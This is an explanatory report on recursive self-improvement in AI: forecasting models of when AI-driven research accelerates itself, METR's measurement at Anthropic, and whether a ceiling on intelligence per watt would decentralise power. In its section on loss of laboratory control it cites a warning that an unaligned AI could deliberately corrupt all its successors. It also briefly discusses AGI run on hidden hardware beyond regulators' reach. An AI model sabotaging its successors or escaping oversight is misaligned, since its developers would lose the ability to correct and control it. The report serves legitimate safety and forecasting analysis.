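# Recursive self-improvement outside the control of AI laboratories, and what a ceiling on intelligence per watt would mean for decentralisation

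## The two claims and the terms they rest on

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve their successors, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. The idea dates from the 1960s. AI companies now use their own models to write code and run experiments for later models. Researchers disagree about how far the process can go and who could stop it.

This report examines two claims about the future of AI, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that AI systems that do AI research could set off rapid self-improvement whatever pace the leading AI companies choose. The second is that if useful intelligence per watt has a ceiling near the efficiency of the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, then AI as capable as a person will one day run on a laptop or a small server. On this argument, power will shift from the owners of large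 data centres to people who run AI on their own machines.

### From Good's machine to recursive self-improvement

Most later writers start from an argument by the statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than any human engineer could. Each of those could then design a better one again, a step Good left implicit. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, takes that passage as its starting point. Good welcomed the prospect, and his opening sentence says that human survival depends on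 building the machine early. He also thought that its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Engineers have since made substantial progress without much of that understanding, by training large networks on data.

The word "unquestionably" is the weak part of Good's argument, which shows that a better machine is possible but gives little indication of how much better each one would be than the last. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing assumption the "proportionality thesis". The thesis, quoted in Cunningham's (2026) catalogue *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This may be false. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) compares machine design with chess,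 where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains in play. By the post's calculation, if intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it will reach roughly T log T after a time T, which is barely faster than linear growth. Going from 100 units of time to 1,000 would multiply intelligence by about 15, so machines would improve themselves without an explosion.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising it, and plausibly coining it, in writings of 2001 and 2008 that extended Good. Yudkowsky meant a "seed AI" that understands and modifies itself, including the parts that do the modifying, rather than a machine that designs another machine. He expected that a process able to improve other processes, once turned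 on itself, would either "flatline, or FOOM", as *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarises his 2008 essay ("FOOM" is his word for a sudden leap in capability). He thought progress at anything like a human pace was very unlikely. AI-assisted research in 2026 looks like neither outcome, though Yudkowsky could fairly reply that people still do part of the work, so nobody has yet turned the process fully on itself.

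### Four things under one name

Writers now use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to mean at least four different things, and much of the disagreement about it comes from switching between these meanings.

The mildest form is assistance. Human researchers choose the problems and judge the results, while AI systems write code, run tests and suggest experiments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls a compounding speed-up of this kind the "prosaic" version of RSI, according to Cunningham's catalogue. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts it as RSI even where humans still do almost all the work. The term is less useful when defined this broadly, because nearly every technology contributes to its own improvement. Chip designers, for example, have used computers to design faster computers for decades.

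Full automation of AI research is much harder to achieve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term RSI for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help, "given enough compute". Anthropic says it has not reached this stage and that reaching it is not inevitable. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask whether AI research is automatable, meaning that AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at equal cost. A laboratory might pass that point and still employ people because of regulation or slowness to change. The researcher Ajeya Cotra divides the long transition into three milestones, which Cunningham reproduces. At "adequacy", AI systems could just barely keep a field going if all the humans left. At "parity", losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing the humans would.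 At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed the work up. Someone who says that AI research "can run without people" might mean any of these.

Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI systems being enough to keep progress in AI capabilities accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. If AI tools double the output of every researcher in a laboratory once, progress runs at twice its old speed and then stays there, or slows again as the easy ideas run out. For acceleration to sustain itself, each gain must speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Full automation does not guarantee this, and Good was too quick to conclude that it did. Acceleration does not strictly require full automation either, since a fixed human staff could remain part of the process. Under this definition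 the outside inputs need not grow, but somebody still supplies the chips and electricity and can withdraw them.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Nobody expects a physical machine to do that, and the paper treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then, perhaps because growth meets an upper limit and levels off into an S-curve. The model could still describe an enormous rise before that point. The paper also shows that growth can outpace every exponential forever without reaching infinity on any date, so even a permanent acceleration need not be an explosion in this strict sense. Outside mathematics, most people use the phrase as Good did, to mean a very fast rise that leaves human ability far behind.

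### Compute, weights and watts

All four depend on computing power, or "compute", which developers use for training, inference and experiments. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Inference is running the finished model to get answers. Developers use experimental compute to test research ideas, usually on a smaller scale, before they commit to a full training run. An AI system that does AI research needs inference to think of an idea, experimental compute to test it, and training compute to build the result into a new model. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of each kind of compute, of data and of human labour among the things that could limit the loop.

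Researchers can also get more from the compute they have. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. One simple measure is the time it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Who can run a model depends on what its developer publishes. Users of a closed model send their requests to the company's data centre, and the company can cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it, and no one can withdraw it. Some ordinary hardware is already suitable. Import AI (2025), Clark's newsletter, noted that Apple's M4 Max chip can run models from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS series, but that proprietary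 models in the cloud remained more capable, especially at reasoning tasks.

Watts measure power, the rate at which a device uses energy, and joules measure the energy itself, a distinction explained in a footnote to *Intelligence per watt*, a technology investor's blog post. One watt is one joule per second. A chip that draws 1,000 watts uses 60,000 joules in a minute, and a 20-watt brain takes 50 minutes to use as much. Comparing their efficiency also requires knowing what each accomplished with that energy. A score that divides accuracy by watts, as the Stanford measure of intelligence per watt does, can make a slow machine look more efficient than it is. A machine that draws half the power of another but takes four times as long to reach the same answer uses twice the energy.

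### Claim one: progress the laboratories do not control

"Whatever pace the leading laboratories choose" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for the others.

"Outside the control of AI laboratories" can mean that a company hands over more and more research to AI systems, and capabilities rise faster than its staff can understand or check. Anthropic describes an early form of this problem, in which human review becomes the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as its Claude models write it. The bottleneck slows the loop down, and the danger comes when a company removes it. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed changes before they enter its codebase. Even so, a company that can switch off its computers has not lost control merely because progress is quick. It would lose control if change came too fast for anyone to react,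 if competition made it too hard to stop, or if the AI systems themselves interfered. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns of the last possibility, saying that a single unaligned AI, one whose aims differ from its makers', could deliberately corrupt all its successors. The same paper lists monthly limits on capability growth and enforced pauses among possible restrictions, which would make little sense if the loop were impossible to control from the start.

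The claim can also mean that other developers carry on when the leaders slow down. This can happen without any loss of control. A voluntary slowdown binds only the companies that agree to it, so a rival with its own chips, staff and AI researchers can keep going. A rival that has been copying the leaders' methods might progress more slowly, because it loses a source of ideas when the leaders stop.

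This claim can also mean that a small group succeeds with little hardware. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that a limited amount of hardware would be enough to run human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do the range of intellectual work that people do) at no less than a fifth of human speed. One reason it gives for studying the question is the prospect of monitoring and regulating such systems worldwide. Inspectors can find a data centre far more easily than a few machines in a spare room. But a group with enough hardware to run such a system might have far too little for the experiments needed to design it. This version of the claim would be the hardest for regulators to deal with if true, and it also requires the most from the technology.

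### Claim two: a ceiling that disperses power

The argument about efficiency has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful intelligence per watt has an upper limit that further research cannot pass.
2. That limit lies near the efficiency of the human brain, so that a brain-equivalent, an AI system that does the cognitive work of one person, draws about 20 watts.
3. Devices that ordinary people and small organisations can afford reach the limit, or come close.
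4. From there on, extra watts buy their owner little extra economic or political power.
5. Power over AI therefore disperses from large data centres to many independent owners.

Some limit surely exists, because erasing one bit of information at a given temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, known as the Landauer limit, and no conventional computer can avoid it. But a limit far above the brain's efficiency would not support the argument, so the argument depends heavily on the second premise. Jacob Cannell makes the fullest case for that premise in *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, where he argues that the brain is already close to the practical limits of energy efficiency. One reply is titled *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* looks at training and estimates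 that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude (a factor of ten trillion), partly because even the brain learns from data that could be greatly improved. That estimate is about training, though, while the 20 watts for a brain-equivalent is the power needed to run it.

Affordability is a separate matter again. A chip can be frugal with electricity and still cost more than a household will pay.

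The argument for decentralisation also assumes that extra watts add little advantage. At 20 watts apiece, a data centre that draws 100 megawatts could run five million brain-equivalents, against one or a few on a laptop. For power over AI to disperse, those five million would have to give their owner an advantage far smaller than in proportion to their number. *Limits of Superintelligence* (2016) starts from a similar ceiling but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that with the end of Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip, the machine intelligence available per joule would stay fixed apart from some large gains in software, and AI progress would then depend on industrial output. On that view, a ceiling favours whoever has the most factories and power stations.

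### Where the claims meet

Self-improvement would raise efficiency quickly until it reached the ceiling on intelligence per watt. While efficiency is rising, a developer with better algorithms gets more from every chip than its rivals do, and its lead may widen. At the ceiling, the leader can't improve efficiency any further, and the others catch up. Any remaining advantage then depends on how much hardware and electricity each developer owns, and on how much that difference matters.

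No known text states both claims together, so this report reconstructs the joint argument from several sources. The self-improvement loop comes from Good and Yudkowsky, the modest hardware requirement from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the ceiling near the brain's efficiency from Cannell, and the dispersal of power from *Intelligence per watt*. These sources were not written as parts of one argument. The investor's post, for example, predicts dispersal from the rising efficiency of local models ("Mainframes became personal. So will your data center."), and its argument does not require a ceiling.

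Cannell argues that progress after machines match the brain will be slower if the brain is already near the practical limits of energy efficiency, which counts against claim one. If the brain fell short of those limits by a factor of a million, hardware could keep improving by about that factor after matching it. Cannell's essay equates this with perhaps two decades of progress at current rates, which an intelligence explosion could compress into a much shorter time. If the brain is near the limits, matching it uses up most of the room for improvement. This inference covers only energy efficiency, and a system might still become more capable by learning more from the same data or drawing more power. But anyone who expects both a violent explosion and a ceiling at 20 watts has to explain what room for improvement would remain. The argument does not affect the version of claim one in which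 rivals carry on while the leaders pause, because that version needs no explosion.

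## When self-improvement would sustain itself

Good assumed that each machine would improve on the last by enough to keep the process going, but he never said how much would be enough. Cunningham, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, built a mathematical model with colleagues to calculate it. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note on their paper, explains that they built the model because AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years, and anyone who assesses the risks needs to know whether that growth will speed up.

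### The loop and its threshold

The model begins with algorithmic efficiency (A) and AI capability (C). When A rises, a company can train a more capable model on the same chips, so C rises. Researchers using that more capable model find further efficiency gains sooner, which raises A again. To isolate this loop, Cunningham and colleagues hold the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute fixed.

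The loop's speed depends on how much each step enlarges or shrinks a gain. Economists measure this as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more efficiency raises capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.3%, the strength of the whole loop is the product of the two elasticities, 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

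Past efficiency gains also affect future gains directly, without AI. Earlier discoveries give researchers a better starting point but leave fewer easy ideas to find. Economists have estimated this direct effect for industries from agriculture to semiconductors and found an elasticity well below 1, which is why steady progress in those industries has taken more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that the direct effect is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

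Acceleration sustains itself when the two effects together exceed 1:

(direct effect of A on its own improvement) + (effect of A on C × effect of C on the improvement of A) > 1

The threshold is 1 because the model counts improvement in absolute units. When A doubles, the amount added each month must also double to keep percentage growth constant. If the total is above 1, the monthly amount more than doubles and percentage growth speeds up. If the total is below 1, efficiency still rises, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

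Small differences matter a lot. For example, suppose that the total stays constant and the first doubling of A takes one year.

| Total elasticity | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about 15% longer | 3.5 years | about 20 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | about 13% shorter | 3.5 months | about 5.8 years |

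Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about 1,000, and they take more than three times as long at 0.8 as at 1.2. The early years differ much less. The second doubling takes just under 14 months at 0.8 and a little over 10 months at 1.2, a difference that noisy data could easily obscure.

At 1.2 the doubling times shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Any number of doublings would fit into about 7.7 years, which is 7.7 times the length of the first. This meets the strict definition of an intelligence explosion. A ceiling on efficiency would cut the explosion short, and a fixed delay would prevent it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. If a laboratory always needs several weeks to train and test each new model, its doubling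 times may keep shrinking, but not fast enough for their sum to be finite.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

To apply the condition to real companies, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from results on many benchmarks. They also combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into one quantity, research effort. The condition is then that the product of three numbers must exceed 1.

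One of them is the return to research, the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because, on the estimate they use, efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have staff numbers and the supply of chips. Another is the response of capability to efficiency. Epoch's data on training compute suggest that each extra ECI point takes about 15% more compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that 15% more efficiency would have the same effect. The third is how much an extra ECI point adds to research effort. At a return of 1, adding 15% is just enough to produce the next 15% of efficiency and so the next point. If it adds more, each point arrives sooner than the last.

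Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

No one has measured that effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from two years of progress. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported in a survey that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

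The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains, and faster engineers do not speed up research by the same factor, because research also needs computers. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point may be rising. If the last eight of the 16 points had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of them would be worth about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

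The 15% threshold could also be wrong. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and research effort is still tripling, the threshold would be about 7% and the loop would already sustain itself. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than before while efficiency improves at its old rate, each unit of effort produces less progress and the threshold is higher than 15%.

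The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the shortfall is much larger. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He bases his chart of the loop's strength on the same elasticity model. He argues that progress shows no sign of running away, while the resources needed to keep up the pace grow exponentially. He admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

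The model in the paper by Cunningham and colleagues can also give a gap of that size if a more capable AI is treated as equivalent to a larger number of automated researchers, instead of using engineers' estimates of how much faster they work. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one ECI point is equivalent to having about 15% to 30% more of these researchers. Multiplying that figure by the share of the research budget spent on running them gives the effect on research effort. If the share were a tenth, a point would add only 1.5% to 3%, which is five to ten times too little. To reach 15%, a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on inference. No laboratory publishes this share, and the trade-off comes from combining two studies of different tasks and different generations of models. The share is still worth watching,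 because a tenfold gap could close quickly if OpenAI's spending on inference for research keeps growing at close to its recent rate.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree with Naam. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, a post on the blog that published Naam's essay, they estimated an economic model of RSI and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has also taken more resources than the one before.

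The evidence suggests that self-improvement does not yet sustain itself, but gives much less support to any particular estimate of how close it is to doing so.

### Delays, and gains that pass between laboratories

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a similar threshold from the mathematics of stability. His central quantity works like the reproduction number of an epidemic, which grows when each case infects more than one other person. Here the question is whether a small gain in AI research ability leads to a larger gain in the next round of development. The reproduction number is

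(potential gain × share of it that survives) ÷ rate at which progress gets harder

The potential gain is what a better AI would add to research productivity if nothing got in its way. Some of that gain is always lost, for example when the AI proposes changes that fail their tests, wait for a reviewer or never reach the next model. Suppose two organisations use equally capable AI, with a potential gain of 2 and a rate of hardening of 1.2. In the first, half the gain survives, so the reproduction number is about 0.83 and improvements fade out over successive rounds. In the second, three quarters of the gain survives, so the reproduction number is 1.25 and improvements build on one another.

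In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, more money, staff or compute does not change the threshold at which self-improvement sustains itself. A larger research programme finds improvements faster, but it also uses up the easy ones faster, and the two effects cancel out. The speed of progress is therefore weak evidence of whether the loop sustains itself. *Iron Makes Iron* reports METR's finding that Anthropic is likely improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but that doubling could happen above or below the threshold.

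Burtsev also includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research, which limits how fast the process can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a development cycle of six months, a small gain would take at least 1.9 years to double, however much money the laboratory spent. A shorter cycle would allow faster growth. At reproduction numbers close to 1, a machine therefore looks very unlikely to take over in an afternoon, but change could still be fast by the standards of governments. An older forecast by Tom Davidson, summarised in *The AI explosion might never happen*, shows how uncertain the timing is. He expected AI to take about 2.9 years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, with an 80% range from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

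Laboratories also learn from each other by reading the same papers, hiring the same people and reusing the same software. Burtsev shows that a group of laboratories can pass the threshold together even if none of them would pass it alone. Suppose there are two identical laboratories, and each gain in one leads to 0.7 of a gain there and 0.4 in the other. Neither could sustain the process in isolation, but together their reproduction number is 1.1. A measurement inside a single company could miss that the group has passed the threshold.

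Burtsev expects progress within one research approach to become harder as the good ideas run out, until the reproduction number falls below 1 again and the process no longer sustains itself. A new architecture or a scientific advance could then make room for more improvement.

### What could weaken the loop

Elasticities can fall, so a loop that passes the threshold today might stop passing it once another input becomes scarce. The input people most often mention is human judgement. AI systems may write code and run tests very well without knowing which problems are worth working on. In that case, each added system helps less, because more of the work waits for the few people who can choose. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts this kind of friction, arguing that loss and repetition increase as developers apply more compute and agents to a problem, so that progress will look more linear than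 exponential.

Some experimental evidence supports this view. METR compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. METR estimates from interviews with contributors that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches but can't reach the rest. However, the agents' performance curve comes from a single run on one well-defined task, and better agents may make more progress before levelling off.

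Other evidence suggests that models' judgement is improving. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at deciding what to do next in AI research. Its 2025 models did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. In a passage quoted in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI is already unusually good, where great persistence turns up many easy gains. He may be right about much of the daily work, but the NanoGPT result suggests that the easy gains can run out.

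Experimental compute is a harder problem, because a laboratory cannot run experiments on chips it does not have, however clever its ideas are. Epoch AI estimated that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and on training that did not feed directly into a released product. If AI systems multiply the number of ideas but each idea still needs its own test, many tests will have to wait until chips are free.

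How much this would slow the loop depends on whether labour can replace compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has the same weight in research, and that weight stays fixed as a laboratory substitutes labour for compute, ten times as much labour with the same compute would produce about 2.2 times as much research. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, the extra labour might add almost nothing once all the chips are busy. But the gain could be much larger than 2.2 times if researchers can get by with less compute by designing smaller experiments or thinking longer before each one.

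Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily AI laboratories can substitute compute for labour from how they responded as the relative price of the two changed. A company that can easily swap one for the other should buy more of whichever has become cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. One obstacle is that no one knows whether larger models need larger experiments. If they do, a laboratory with more chips might not be able to run more useful experiments than before.

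Laboratories could find out by giving some randomly chosen teams more people and others more compute, though this would be expensive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, argues that such tests are needed because experts disagree wildly about a question that could decide how concentrated economic and military power becomes. A cheaper method is to ask research managers, whose guesses would be better informed than anyone else's, how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

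A related difficulty is that many algorithmic improvements seem to help mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme version of the model, better algorithms stop helping once they need more compute than is available, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips reaches a plateau. The 15% threshold assumes that this does not happen. Cunningham and colleagues, who raise this objection, reply that researchers have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year, and that researchers with a fixed supply would look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university groups already do. This is plausible, but laboratories have had little reason to try it so far.

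Data may also limit self-improvement. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay on Patel's website, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), at least 50,000 times as many. The essay argues that most recent progress has come from adding more and better data, much of which human experts write for one skill at a time. If so, an AI system that improves the training code would be working on a smaller source of progress than data.

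According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, optimists about rapid progress expect automated researchers to overcome the bottleneck by generating artificial data and practice environments, then developing a learning method that needs as little data as humans do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion but probably won't stop it from accelerating. The human brain shows that learning from far less data is possible, but AI systems trained with present methods may not be able to discover how.

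The objection about data is also weaker for AI research than for most other work. Unlike a system learning to manage a hospital, an AI system that changes a training program can produce its own practice data, because it can run the program and check whether it got faster.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

Some kinds of progress are much easier to automate than others because their results are easier to check, and this could produce an acceleration that soon runs out. Training a model involves many algorithms, but suppose there were only two, each accounting for half the cost. If AI made one of them 100 times cheaper and the other stayed the same, the total cost would fall by only about half. Further improvements to the first algorithm would barely reduce the total, because the laboratory would still have to pay for the second. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth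 spurt". While it lasts, a laboratory might measure a loop well above the threshold.

Individual algorithms can also have low ceilings. If a kernel, the low-level code that carries out a calculation on a chip, already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, no human or AI researcher can improve it by more than a factor of two. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making inference faster. They expect it to help less in designing new architectures, where a laboratory may need a large and expensive test to see whether an idea works. Some large early gains will therefore be poor guides to later progress. A temporary burst of progress could still matter a great deal if it lasted long enough to produce AI systems that can work on the neglected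 parts.

The self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. The condition for self-sustaining improvement does not include broad capabilities, which make AI valuable across the economy. AI research could therefore accelerate for years while AI made slow progress at nursing or running a business.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, efficiency gains must keep carrying over into them. They might stop if, for example, practical work requires data that no one has collected. Naam expects a split like this between fields. He thinks AI is already superhuman in games such as chess and Go, and is becoming so in formal mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. But he argues that superhuman mathematics does not automatically bring superhuman judgement in other fields.

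A narrow acceleration may become a general one. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system could discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning while in use, and either would help with almost every kind of work. An acceleration that stays narrow could still do harm. Software is one of the fields where results are easiest to check, and so much of the world runs on it that rapid progress there would have effects far outside the laboratories.

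### What the condition implies for claim one

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on a company's intentions. If the total is above 1, a laboratory's progress will accelerate even if it stops hiring and buys no more chips, at least until the elasticities fall. This supports the part of claim one about runaway progress inside a company. To stop the acceleration, the company would have to take compute away from the loop or let fewer of the AI's improvements through to the next model. In Burtsev's model, slower human review lets fewer improvements through, so a company can push its own reproduction number below 1 by insisting on checks.

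Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a probability of about 50% that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI has automated the research. The estimate leaves out any human action to slow AI down, so it covers only what the technology might permit. For claim one to hold, it must also be true that no one who could interrupt the process would do so.

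The condition does include terms for experimental compute, inference, training compute and data, all of which large companies own. These all affect how strongly one improvement leads to another. Size becomes a greater advantage when Cunningham and colleagues add money to their model. A company with better AI models earns more revenue or attracts more investment, buys more chips, and trains even better AI models. This financial loop adds to the algorithmic one, so the two together could pass the threshold when neither does so alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect the financial loop to be slower than the algorithmic one, and it is open only to a developer that customers or investors are willing to pay.

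If the leading companies slowed down together, the effect on their rivals would depend on how much of the rivals' gains come from the leaders' work. In the two-laboratory example, stopping one laboratory leaves the other with a reproduction number of 0.7, so its improvements no longer sustain each other. A rival that could reach 1.1 on its own would keep accelerating.

The elasticities determine only whether progress speeds up. Its initial speed depends on the resources that go in, so a small group would start more slowly. If the elasticities total 1.2, a large laboratory whose first doubling takes one year would complete the whole series of doublings in 7.7 years. A group with the same elasticities but so little compute that its first doubling takes ten years would need 77 years.

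## How much AI speeds up AI research in the laboratories today

Outsiders can only guess at the strength of the self-improvement loop, because the companies keep most of the relevant figures private. In 2026 Anthropic let one outside group, METR, investigate, and METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best evidence so far on whether research inside a laboratory is already moving faster than its managers intend or can follow.

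### The measurement at Anthropic

METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

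For its main measurement, METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since that date, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Unreleased models affect this result. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express explains that they include three that METR knew only as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The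 internal scores make that interpretation hard to defend. They also mean that anyone who tracks progress through released models will learn about an acceleration months after it begins.

The confidence interval covers only the noise in one method of calculation. Other reasonable choices gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

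All these figures describe progress on well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, where it is harder to say what a good answer is. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on a growing number of its benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure. But METR also saw signs that the AECI has at times risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

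### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing, but no faster than before.

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, which is a share of the increase in speed, not of the research itself. If Anthropic's progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, it would still be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

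*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a rival explanation in which AI deserves much less of the credit. Progress at the frontier of the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which they train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of the time were too weak. Each company's progress has doubled in speed once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did.

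This explanation would account for METR's finding of non-AI causes in late 2025, and perhaps for its lower figure of 1.4, since a comparison that includes OpenAI's models already contains the earlier acceleration. In 2027, Anthropic's progress should settle at the new speed if the company was catching up on a training method, but should keep getting faster if its models are speeding up the research that produces their successors. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen again recently, but a year of scores from one company is too short a record to show whether progress is steady at the new speed or still accelerating.

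METR's reasons for the 80% might help to decide between them, but Anthropic has redacted those reasons. The terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages and published a shorter one, in which it was free to say that material had been redacted and which conclusions depended on that material. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

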